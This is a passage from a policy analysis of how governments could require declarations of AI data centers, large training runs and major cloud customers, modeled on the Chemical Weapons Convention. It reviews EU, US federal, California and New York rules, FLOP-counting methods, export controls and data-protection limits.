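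*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that only 36 percent of eligible data centers, about 770, had filed by April 2026, and that the Commission considered only 80 percent of their data reliable.

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission proposed to add a public label for each data center, and the European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). In the July draft that Linklaters describes, the label would grade energy and water efficiency from August 2027. The draft would exempt data centers that support defense, and copying that exemption would leave a large gap in an AI treaty. A review due by the end of 2028 could add measures of how well the computing equipment performs.

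In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a yearly survey on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that Form EIA-872 would cover every data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, and that the agency would publish only aggregate results. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the form still needs federal approval. The notice does not list the questions or state whether companies would have to answer, although EIA told senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey. The questions may resemble those in the voluntary trials that EIA (2026) announced in March, which covered energy sources, electricity use, site characteristics and servers.

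Several bills would go further, but Congress has passed none of them:

- H.R. 9183, the House version of the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would require operators of AI data centers above 50 MW to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that a 2024 version left participation up to companies.
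- H.R. 10950, the Data Center Oversight Act, would require operators to disclose who owns a data center and how much energy and water it uses. As Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, reports, it covers proposed data centers as well as existing ones.
- S. 5054, a Senate bill, would set a threshold of 25 MW whether or not a site is used for AI, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

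These bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The 50 MW bill will then have better prospects in the House, because Democrats will control the chamber and all the bill's named sponsors are Democrats.

The 50 MW bill also comes closest to measuring computing capacity. The Senate text would have the EPA write reporting rules that cover electricity capacity and "performance per watt". If the agency defined performance as peak FLOP/s, multiplying the two figures would give a rough estimate of a site's computing speed. But the bill leaves that definition to the EPA, and the bill's purpose is to measure environmental effects.

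Even perfect energy data would not show what the chips were used for. If 100,000 H100s and their servers ran at full power for a year, they would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours, excluding cooling. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they could perform 1.25 × 10²⁷ operations in that time. A developer could use them for a single training run, for 125 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, or only to answer users' questions, and the yearly electricity total could be the same in each case.

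### Why national totals would protect few firms

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country with only one phosgene producer reveals that company's output when it declares its national total. This problem would be common in computing because a small number of companies own much of the capacity and some countries may have only one large AI data center.

The EU's rules only partly prevent its published statistics from revealing a single operator's data. The Commission may publish average efficiency for a type or size of data center within a country only if at least three data centers are in that category, but all three can belong to one company. The rule does not apply to the country's total installed power or energy use, so if only one data center there reports, the published total is that data center's own figure.

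A published national total can reveal one company's capacity even when it covers several companies. Suppose four companies in a country own 400,000, 300,000, 40,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the government publishes the total of 750,000. The second-largest company can subtract its own 300,000 and conclude that the largest has at most 450,000, which is only 12.5 percent too high. If it knows roughly what the two small companies own, it can make a more accurate estimate. Statistical agencies often withhold a total when one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure this closely. If the country had only two companies, each could work out the other's capacity exactly.

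Publishing totals more often reveals more about individual companies. A government might publish them as often as Scher and colleagues propose that it update its register. If the total then rose by 120,000 in a quarter when only one company opened a new campus, competitors would know roughly how large that campus was.

Governments could publish broad ranges instead. If the total in the example appeared as "500,000 to 1 million", the second-largest company could work out only that its rival had between 150,000 and 650,000 chips, even if it knew exactly how many the small firms owned. But a range that wide could also prevent other countries from noticing a new cluster of 100,000 chips, which would defeat much of the purpose of declaring.

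Companies would therefore have to rely on officials to keep the returns secret. The EU already requires this for the energy data it collects. The Commission sees every return and national governments see those from their own territory, but neither may disclose figures for individual data centers. According to Schmidt and Joyner, Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed this confidentiality clause, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate the EU's obligations on public access to environmental information.

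## Declaring large training runs

Governments would need a separate declaration for each large training run to learn what the chips in a declared data center computed. No international body collects such declarations. The European Union requires developers to notify it of the largest models they train. The United States drafted a more detailed reporting rule in 2024 but never brought it into force. California and New York regulate the companies that train such models but don't require them to report individual runs.

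### What a return would say

None of these laws requires all the information that a declaration modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would include. The table shows what a full declaration might contain for a hypothetical training run. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour.

| Item | Example entry | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Name, address and country | Developer and compute provider |
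| Site | Registration number of each data center | Developer and compute provider |
| Start and end | 1 to 30 March 2027 | Developer and compute provider |
| Chips | 100,000 H100s for 70 million chip-hours | Developer and compute provider |
| Total computation | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Developer, and the provider roughly |
| Purpose | General-purpose language model | Developer |
| Earlier models used | None | Developer |
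| Resulting model | Name, and size of 500 billion weights | Developer |

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers could probably tell, from records they largely hold already, whether a customer is training a large model and how much computation the customer has used. Providers can't tell what kind of data the customer is training on unless they can see its code and data. Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring reports from both developers and cloud companies, which would give officials two accounts of the upper half of the table but only the developer's account of the lower half.

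"Purpose" is the vaguest entry, because a developer can put a finished model to unplanned uses. The chemical forms avoid this problem by using a code. A code for the main type of training data would be more informative than a statement of intent, since a model trained mostly on genetic sequences raises different concerns from one trained on web pages.

Chemical companies report some activities both before and after they happen, and there are good reasons to do the same for training runs. Advance notice lets inspectors visit while the run is under way, but it can only give planned figures. A later report can give actual figures, but by then the model already exists. Annual deadlines would be too slow, because a run can start and finish between two of them. The deadlines would have to depend on the run, with a forecast shortly before it starts, an update if it grows, and a final report when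 it ends.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based on how American regulators certify aircraft, would require a license for each large run rather than just a declaration in advance. Before the run began, the regulator would have to authorize it after reviewing the model's details, a timeline and a forecast of how its abilities would develop.

### Two ways to count FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods of estimating the computation in a training run. One starts from the model and its data:

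FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, a chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 33.3 trillion tokens therefore needs:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.33 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

The formula assumes that every weight is used for every token, but many large models use only some of their weights for each one. If this model used 50 billion of its 500 billion weights per token, the developer would have to enter 50 billion. Entering 500 billion would overstate the total tenfold.

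The other method starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve, which is well below 100 percent because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. For 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization:

100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 = 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

10²⁶ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁹) = 2.53 million seconds, or about 29 days

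The result depends heavily on utilization, the one figure an outsider cannot easily check. At 50 percent the same run would take 23 days, and at 30 percent it would take 39. A compute provider who knew only that the chips had been busy for 29 days, and guessed a utilization between 30 and 50 percent, could only narrow the total to between 0.75 and 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chip-hours for those 29 days would be 70 million whatever the utilization.

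Developers also have to use the chip's peak speed at the numerical precision of their run, because all operations count equally under the guidelines, whatever their precision. A run that used only the H100's faster 8-bit arithmetic could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days at the same utilization.

The two methods can also give different totals for the same run. Under the guidelines, developers need not count calculations that chips repeat to save memory. The formula based on weights and tokens leaves these out, but the hardware formula includes them if the developer measures utilization by how busy the chips were.

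Developers must report the total to two significant figures, but the guidelines accept an estimate that the developer judges to be accurate to within 30 percent. A reported total of 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore mean anything from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵. The margin matters most near a threshold. A developer that estimates 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, above the EU's notification threshold of 10²⁵.

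### What belongs to a run

Both formulas work best for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general abilities from a large body of data. Developers now do much more to a model after pre-training, and some of that work is hard to assign to a particular run. The EU guidelines give the most detailed rules on what to count toward the 10²⁵ threshold.

| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
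| Pre-training and any later training that changes the weights | Yes |
| Generating training data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating training data that anyone can access | No |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training a larger model whose outputs the new one learns from | No |
| Training separate models that score the new one's answers | No |
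| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Failed experiments | No |

Leaving out discarded samples can understate the computation used in reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor those that scored well. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, while learning from it takes six. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and trains on the best 10. Generating the answers takes 200 units of computation and training takes 60, for a total of 260. A developer who applied the standard formula to the 10 answers would report only 60. The hardware formula can instead overstate the total, because chips that are generating text often run far below 40 percent of their peak speed.

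The exception for public data is harder to defend. The Commission reasons that developers may be unable to distinguish synthetic text from other text on the internet. This makes sense for data a developer finds online, but a company knows which data it generated itself. As written, the exception would let a company use a large amount of compute to generate a synthetic dataset, publish the dataset, and leave that compute out of its total.

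Distillation can lower a declared total much further. A developer trains a large "parent" model and teaches a smaller one to imitate its answers. If the parent took 10²⁶ FLOP and the smaller model took 5 × 10²⁴, including the compute used to generate the answers, only the second figure counts for the smaller model. That figure is a poor guide to the smaller model's abilities, though it may be a reasonable measure of its training. A training return could name the parent model, as Schedule 1 laboratories name their precursors, without adding the parent's FLOP to the total.

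Merging models can produce a large total of training compute without a large training run. If a developer combines the weights of two models, each trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the merged model has a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer would have to notify the Commission even if the merger itself took a few minutes on one computer.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller, more specialized dataset. If the original developer fine-tunes a model, the EU adds that computation to the model's total, even after release. If another company does it, that company generally becomes responsible for the modified model only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that cannot find or estimate the original figure uses a third of the notification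 threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large.

A training run spread across several sites is easier to cover in a training-run declaration than in a capacity declaration, because the developer can list all the sites together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that data centers with as few as 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run. Twenty such sites using H100s would finish the example run in the same 29 days if the links between them caused no delay.

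National borders make this harder if, as with chemicals, each government declares only what happens on its own territory. If the twenty sites were divided equally among five countries, each country would host 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the run, and none would have a run above 10²⁶ to declare. The developer's government would therefore have to file one return for the whole run and send a copy to each host country.

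A training return does not cover computation after training. Developers can often get better results from a finished model by letting it generate more text as it works through a problem. This does not change the model's weights, but it can use as much computing power as training. For example, a model that uses all of its 500 billion weights for every token, at two operations per weight, would perform 10²⁶ operations to generate 100 trillion tokens. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on pre-training but acknowledges that agreements may later have to cover other training and the use of finished models.

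Even for training, one total cannot serve every purpose. The EU's figure is meant to indicate how capable a model might be, so it makes sense to exclude tests and failed experiments. But accounting for a data center's chip time requires counting everything the chips did. The site in the example has about 146 million chip-hours available in two months, and the declared run uses 70 million of them. Unless the developer also reports its tests and experiments, officials cannot rule out a second run of the same size in the remaining 76 million. A useful declaration would give the FLOP that went into the model and, separately, all the chip-hours the developer used.

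### The American attempt, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models" would report on the models' training, the protection of their weights and the results of safety tests. The order used this term for large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health, for example by helping people without expertise make chemical weapons. In addition, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster would report its existence, location and total computing power.

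The department gave the work to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects American companies' chemical declarations. On 26 January 2024 the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. On 11 September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have covered training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. No model had passed the training threshold when *Certified Safe* appeared in mid-2024, so the rule was mainly about future plans.

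The proposed procedure was as follows:

- Companies would email the bureau by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, listing any covered runs or clusters planned for the next six months.
- The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
- The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one.
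- A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

The final requirement resembles the three-year rule for Schedule 2 chemical sites. The rest is less like a chemical declaration, which has fixed fields. The proposal listed only topics that the bureau's questions had to cover: the company's training activities and how it protected them, who owned and held the weights, the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and anything else relevant to safety or national security. The bureau could have asked for the site, dates and FLOP total of each run, but the proposed rule did not require them.

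The quarterly calendar also left a gap. Suppose a company decided on 20 April to start a 29-day run on 1 May. It would already have filed its April notice, and the next would not be due until 15 July, more than six weeks after the run ended. Under the EU's two-week limit, the company would have to notify by 4 May. A rule like the one for additional Schedule 2 production would require notice by 26 April, five days before the run began.

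The proposal defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, but did not specify whether successive stages counted as one run. A company that used 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations for pre-training and 0.5 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning would have exceeded the threshold only if the two stages were added together.

The duty applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. An American developer would therefore have had to report a training run in a data center abroad, but a foreign developer that rented American chips from abroad would not have. The executive order sought to cover such customers through their cloud providers instead.

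The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defense. The bureau argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software would need advanced AI models, so the government had to know who was developing these models and whether the models were reliable and secure against attack. It said the government also needed to prepare for adversaries that might use such models to develop weapons.

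Under this argument, the bureau could act without a new law, but the reports formally counted as a survey of the defense industry. A general duty to declare dangerous technology, like the one for chemicals, would have needed a different legal basis.

The proposal was open for comment until 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinished in mid-November. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never issued a final rule. American chemical companies' duty to declare has lasted much longer because it rests on a treaty and an act of Congress, which a president cannot revoke by executive order.

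### What developers must file now

Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act imposes a duty that is triggered by training a particular model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP or the developer knows that it will. The law then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission's guidelines say that developers should estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training starts, because companies reserve chips well before a large run. Developers that expect to stay below the threshold must keep counting compute for as long as they develop the model.

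In the notification, the developer identifies the model, gives its FLOP estimate and explains how it arrived at the figure. The developer does not have to name the data center, give the dates of the run or list the chips, although an explanation based on the hardware formula would have to include some of this information.

A company must provide more information if it wants to argue that its model is not among the most advanced and so should not count as a systemic risk. The Commission expects actual or forecast test results, and strongly advises the company to add the model's size, the amount of training data and the training methods. The company cannot use its safeguards as an argument, and its obligations continue while the Commission decides.

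The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, while the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin on 2 August. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

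The Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or affects people's rights in the EU. But a developer could still train a very large model and use it only for its own research without notifying anyone. Under the chemical rules, by contrast, a factory that makes phosgene must declare it even if all of it is consumed on site.

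California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Both laws count the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the definitions published by Counsel Stack for California and the New York State Senate for New York. This settles the question that the 2024 federal proposal left open, although neither definition mentions synthetic data. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, so it cannot avoid the law by delaying release.

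Neither California nor New York requires developers to declare each training run. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. New York has similar requirements and adds a register of developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which opened on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services runs the register.

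The statute, published by the New York State Senate as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a share of the office's costs. The statement must give the company's names, its main address and New York offices, its major owners and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of at least 50 percent.

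The office will publish the names of the companies that file. Readers will be able to infer from the list that a company has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations, but not which model, when or where. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially or a model changes owner. Because the statement contains information only about the company, a company that trains ten such models in two years could file the same statement as a company that trains one.

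## Declaring cloud customers

When a developer declares a training run on rented chips, its compute provider could give a second account of that run by declaring its largest customers. No international body collects such declarations from providers. US export rules now require some data centers to investigate who their customers are. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader requirement, which has not come into force.

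### What a provider can see

The table shows what an official could learn from a provider's billing and technical records without anyone reading the customer's code or data.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name, company papers and payment details | Who signed the contract and who paid | Who is behind the customer and who will get the model |
| Chip-hours | The most computation the customer can have done | How efficiently it used the chips |
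| Cluster size and duration | Whether a single large training run was possible | Whether the chips did one job or many |
| Traffic between chips | Whether the customer was probably training a model or running one | What the model learned |
| Traffic to and from the internet | Whether the chips were serving many users | Who the users were and what they wanted |

Traffic between chips is the least obvious of these records. During training, each chip processes its share of the data, then all of them exchange results before the next step, so the cluster produces bursts of traffic at regular intervals. In a cluster that answers users' questions, chips work in small groups that exchange little data with one another, and the load rises and falls with the users' day. Reinforcement learning blurs the difference because the chips alternate between generating answers and training on them. A customer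 could also disguise a training run with dummy traffic, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems.

Traffic patterns don't reveal a model's purpose, because a model that designs proteins and one that writes advertisements can look much the same from outside. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which protects data even while a chip is processing it, will one day let customers prove what a model is for without handing over their data, but this needs more research.

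Resellers are a more immediate problem. They buy computing time in bulk and sell it on, so what looks to a provider like one very large customer may be fifty small ones, or one large customer that prefers not to be identified.

Not everyone who uses chips rents them. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer only ready-made models, so a business could use a great deal of computing time through another company's chatbot without counting as a customer. They include companies that run AI on their own chips, because otherwise a developer such as Google could avoid the rules by calling its use internal.

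### From banks to data centers

The idea of declaring customers comes from banking. Banks must establish who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government impose similar duties on compute providers. The government would set a threshold high enough to exclude customers who are not developing the most advanced models, and would adjust it over time. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report "high-risk entities". Egan and Heim also wanted the government to hire people who could run the scheme, and to persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules.

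*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim, Egan and others published the following year, compares providers with airlines as well as banks. Airlines check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse to carry some people. A compute provider could likewise check that customers had met their legal duties and cut off those that had not. Providers able to support the most advanced AI are far fewer than banks, which should make them easier to supervise.

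Heim and colleagues distinguish keeping records from reporting them. In many cases, they would have the provider keep the information and release it only when existing law requires, for example in response to a warrant. Officials could use these records to trace a customer after an accident or an attack, but would have to suspect somebody before they learned anything. For large training runs, they think a duty to report without being asked may be justified. Only this last duty is a declaration in the CWC's sense.

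They describe their scheme as a concept rather than a finished policy, and say that it depends on several countries adopting it. If only one country did, customers could move their work to a provider in another.

### A customer return, step by step

Neither paper provides a form that a company could fill in, but the steps are fairly clear. Suppose a country requires its providers to report any customer that uses more than 7 million H100-hours in a quarter. At 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, that is about 10²⁵ FLOP.

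The provider first identifies the customer, a British company, from its registration papers. It then looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Banking rules often set the threshold at a 25 percent stake. Here a founder owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns half of the customer, so the founder's indirect stake is 30 percent. If the founder owned 45 percent of the holding company, the indirect stake would be 22.5 percent, and the provider would have to ask who controls the customer in practice.

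Next, the provider adds up the usage on the customer's accounts. The British company used 3.0 million H100-hours from January to March, and its American subsidiary used 2.5 million. A sister company in Singapore used another 2.0 million, which it bought through a reseller. None of them exceeds the threshold alone, but together they used 7.5 million. The provider can find the Singapore company only if the reseller has to identify its own customers and pass on their names.

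The total is above the threshold, so the provider files a return with the National Authority.

| Item | Example entry | Where the provider gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, address and registration number | Company papers |
| Beneficial owner | The founder, with 30 percent | Customer and company registers |
| Accounts | Three, one of them through a reseller | Own records and the reseller |
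| Computing time | 7.5 million H100-hours | Billing records |
| Largest cluster | 2,048 H100s for 50 days | Billing records |
| Apparent use | Mostly training | Traffic between chips |
| Stated purpose | Language model for customer service | Customer's word |

The entry for the largest cluster matters because a total across affiliates can be misleading. Together, the three companies used enough chip-hours to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, but they may have trained three unrelated smaller models. The 2,048 chips in the largest cluster could have performed only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 50 days.

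A customer that divides its work between providers is harder to detect. If it buys 4 million H100-hours from each of two companies, neither has to report it. To add the figures together, the National Authority could require providers to report customers from 1 million H100-hours upward and apply the 7 million threshold itself. A customer using 7 million H100-hours would then need at least eight providers to avoid being reported at all. However, officials would also receive the names of many more customers whose work was of no concern.

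### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule proposed on 29 January 2024, is the most detailed official plan for identifying cloud customers. It drew on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. The second, Executive Order 14110, added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

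Every American provider of rented computing infrastructure would have had to run a "customer identification program" to verify the identities of its foreign customers and their beneficial owners. It would have described the program to the Commerce Department but kept the customers' details itself. Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, notes that providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers comply, and that the Commerce Secretary could have prohibited dealings with particular foreign customers or whole countries.

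The proposal would have required providers to name a customer to the department only when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It left the technical definition of such a model to the Secretary. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition might cover every sufficiently large model, whatever its purpose. Such a definition would at least have been easier for providers to apply, since they can estimate a model's size much better than its usefulness to hackers.

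Cloud companies and their trade associations objected to the cost, the intrusion on customers' privacy and the risk of losing foreign business. The law firm Morrison Foerster also described the identification duties as expansive. A provider has to check its American customers too in order to tell which customers are foreign, and the duty to identify foreign customers applied regardless of how much computing power they rented. Hackers can still sign up with stolen identities. Heim and colleagues, who support customer checks, accept that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments, and suggest that some measures then under discussion were too broad.

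These are good arguments against checking everyone who briefly rents a server, but they are weaker against a return limited to the largest customers. At $2 an hour, the 7.5 million H100-hours in the example would cost $15 million, and a provider will normally want to know who is behind a contract of that size before it sets the chips aside. Far fewer foreign competitors can supply thousands of chips at once than can supply a single server.

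The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) accepted comments until 29 April 2024 and had not issued a final rule by the time President Biden left office. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed the department to require the reports on AI training. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, so the department could still complete the identification program, but there is no sign that it has.

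### Export rules and Chinese customers

The United States has since dealt with cloud customers through export controls. These restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but for years they did not cover renting time on chips in other countries. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014.

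The Bureau of Industry and Security at first sought customer information from companies that wanted easier access to chips. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allowed data centers in certain countries to apply for approval in advance. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to supply detailed information about their customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) let exporters apply to ship Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips to China without facing a presumption of denial. In return, the exporter had to describe the recipient's customer checks and list any remote users who were expected to rent the chips and were based, or had a parent company, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The recipient needed the bureau's permission to pass model weights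 trained with the chips to a user not listed in the application.

Such a list gives a government customers' names, as a customer declaration would. But the exporter draws it up before the chips have been delivered or used, and only to get a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, applies to data centers worldwide. Exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance in May. They now also need one if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

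Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 counts for 15,824, so 759 of them reach it. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would take about five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1. Chips in separate data centers count together if the sites are networked to work as one.

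The duty continues after the chips arrive. Suppose a Japanese data center rents 700 of its H100s to a company whose parent is in Shanghai. That comes to 11.1 million, which is below the threshold, so no license is needed. If the customer later rents another 100, the total rises to 12.7 million and the data center must get a license, even if it bought the chips years ago from somebody else. Data centers already supplying such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

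Data-center operators therefore have to know their customers well. The bureau requires "robust due diligence", including on direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Banks look for the person who is a customer's beneficial owner, whereas the license depends on the location of a head office. A Singapore company with a Canadian founder and a parent in Shenzhen would raise no concern in a beneficial-owner check but would need a license.

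How the threshold applies to several customers at once is less clear. The bureau's text refers in some places to computing power supplied to "companies" and in another to "an entity". If eight unrelated Chinese start-ups rent 100 H100s each, they exceed the limit only if their use is added together. In that case, the data center would have to identify the parent company of every tenant, however small.

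The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. A provider cannot reliably distinguish these from other AI systems using chip-hours and traffic, so it must rely largely on the customer's word. A company that wants to train something else could easily claim this exemption falsely.

The bureau's summary describes data centers' duties as due diligence and licensing. It mentions reports only as a condition for sending chips to American companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand without a license. A data center that applies for a license to serve a Chinese customer will presumably have to identify that customer. A data center with only Japanese customers has to check them but has no comparable reason to name them to the US government. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

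### How far this follows the chemical model

Under the CWC, factories that process or consume enough of a Schedule 2 chemical file their own declarations, and governments report their total trade in it with each country. The chemical's maker does not name its buyers.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires recipients' names in two situations. For Schedule 1 chemicals, its Verification Annex requires a declared facility to report the recipient and purpose of each shipment, even within the country. These chemicals have almost no commercial market, so the list is short. Before a member exports a Schedule 3 chemical to one of the few states outside the treaty, the member's government must obtain a certificate from that state naming the end user. The American remote-access rule is more like this certificate than an annual declaration, since in both cases the exporter's government wants to know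 about particular users because of their country.

Proposals that present customer checks as part of a CWC-style regime combine two models. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, place know-your-customer duties alongside declarations of data centers. The combination may be sensible, but the CWC's record is no evidence that providers can identify their customers accurately or that governments will agree to share the names.

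A system closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention would require cloud customers to declare their own computing, as chemical consumers declare their chemicals. The provider would report only totals, such as 40 million H100-hours supplied to customers in Brazil and 90 million to customers at home. This would reveal much less about individual businesses. But inspectors can visit a chemical consumer's plant, while a cloud customer may have only an account and a rented office. If the customer fails to file, the provider is often the only other company that knows it exists.

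For that reason, an AI regime probably needs named customers, at least the largest ones. Providers could give the names only to the National Authority, subject to the legal limits on what they may disclose, and the international body could receive totals by country. The international body would then know about as much about cloud customers as the OPCW knows about the buyers of thiodiglycol, and it would depend on each government to investigate the companies in its own files.

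## Privacy, data-protection and secrecy laws

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data center near Frankfurt through a German subsidiary. From January to March it rents 4,000 H100s to a German company whose parent is in Shenzhen. The customer runs the chips around the clock and uses 8.6 million H100-hours, more than the 7 million that triggered a customer return in the earlier example. An international body then asks the provider for the customer's name and usage.

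No body with that power exists, but the laws that would apply to its request do. Much depends on who is asking.

| Who asks | Effect on the provider in Germany |
|---|---|
| A German authority, under German or EU law | It must answer |
| A US authority, under American law | Its American parent may have to answer, but EU law limits what the subsidiary may hand over |
| A Chinese authority, under Chinese law | None, although the customer's parent must obey |
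| An international body with no German or EU law behind it | It has no duty to answer, and may break the law if it does |

### Personal data and company data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to the personal data in a customer return. Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a human being. The regulation's preamble excludes a company's name, legal form and contact details. The customer's name and its 8.6 million H100-hours are therefore not personal data, unless the company's name identifies a person.

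A full declaration would still name some people, such as the customer's beneficial owner and the employee who signed the contract. Data-protection law also covers a researcher who rents chips in her own name. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of beneficial owners to the general public, but it left officials' access in place. So a government could collect owners' names more easily than it could publish them.

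The provider needs a legal ground to disclose personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR allows processing that is "necessary for compliance with a legal obligation", but the obligation must come from EU law or a member state's law. A German statute implementing a treaty would qualify, but a letter from the international body or an American order would not. The provider could instead claim a legitimate interest in answering, but it would have to weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned, which makes this ground poorly suited to quarterly declarations.

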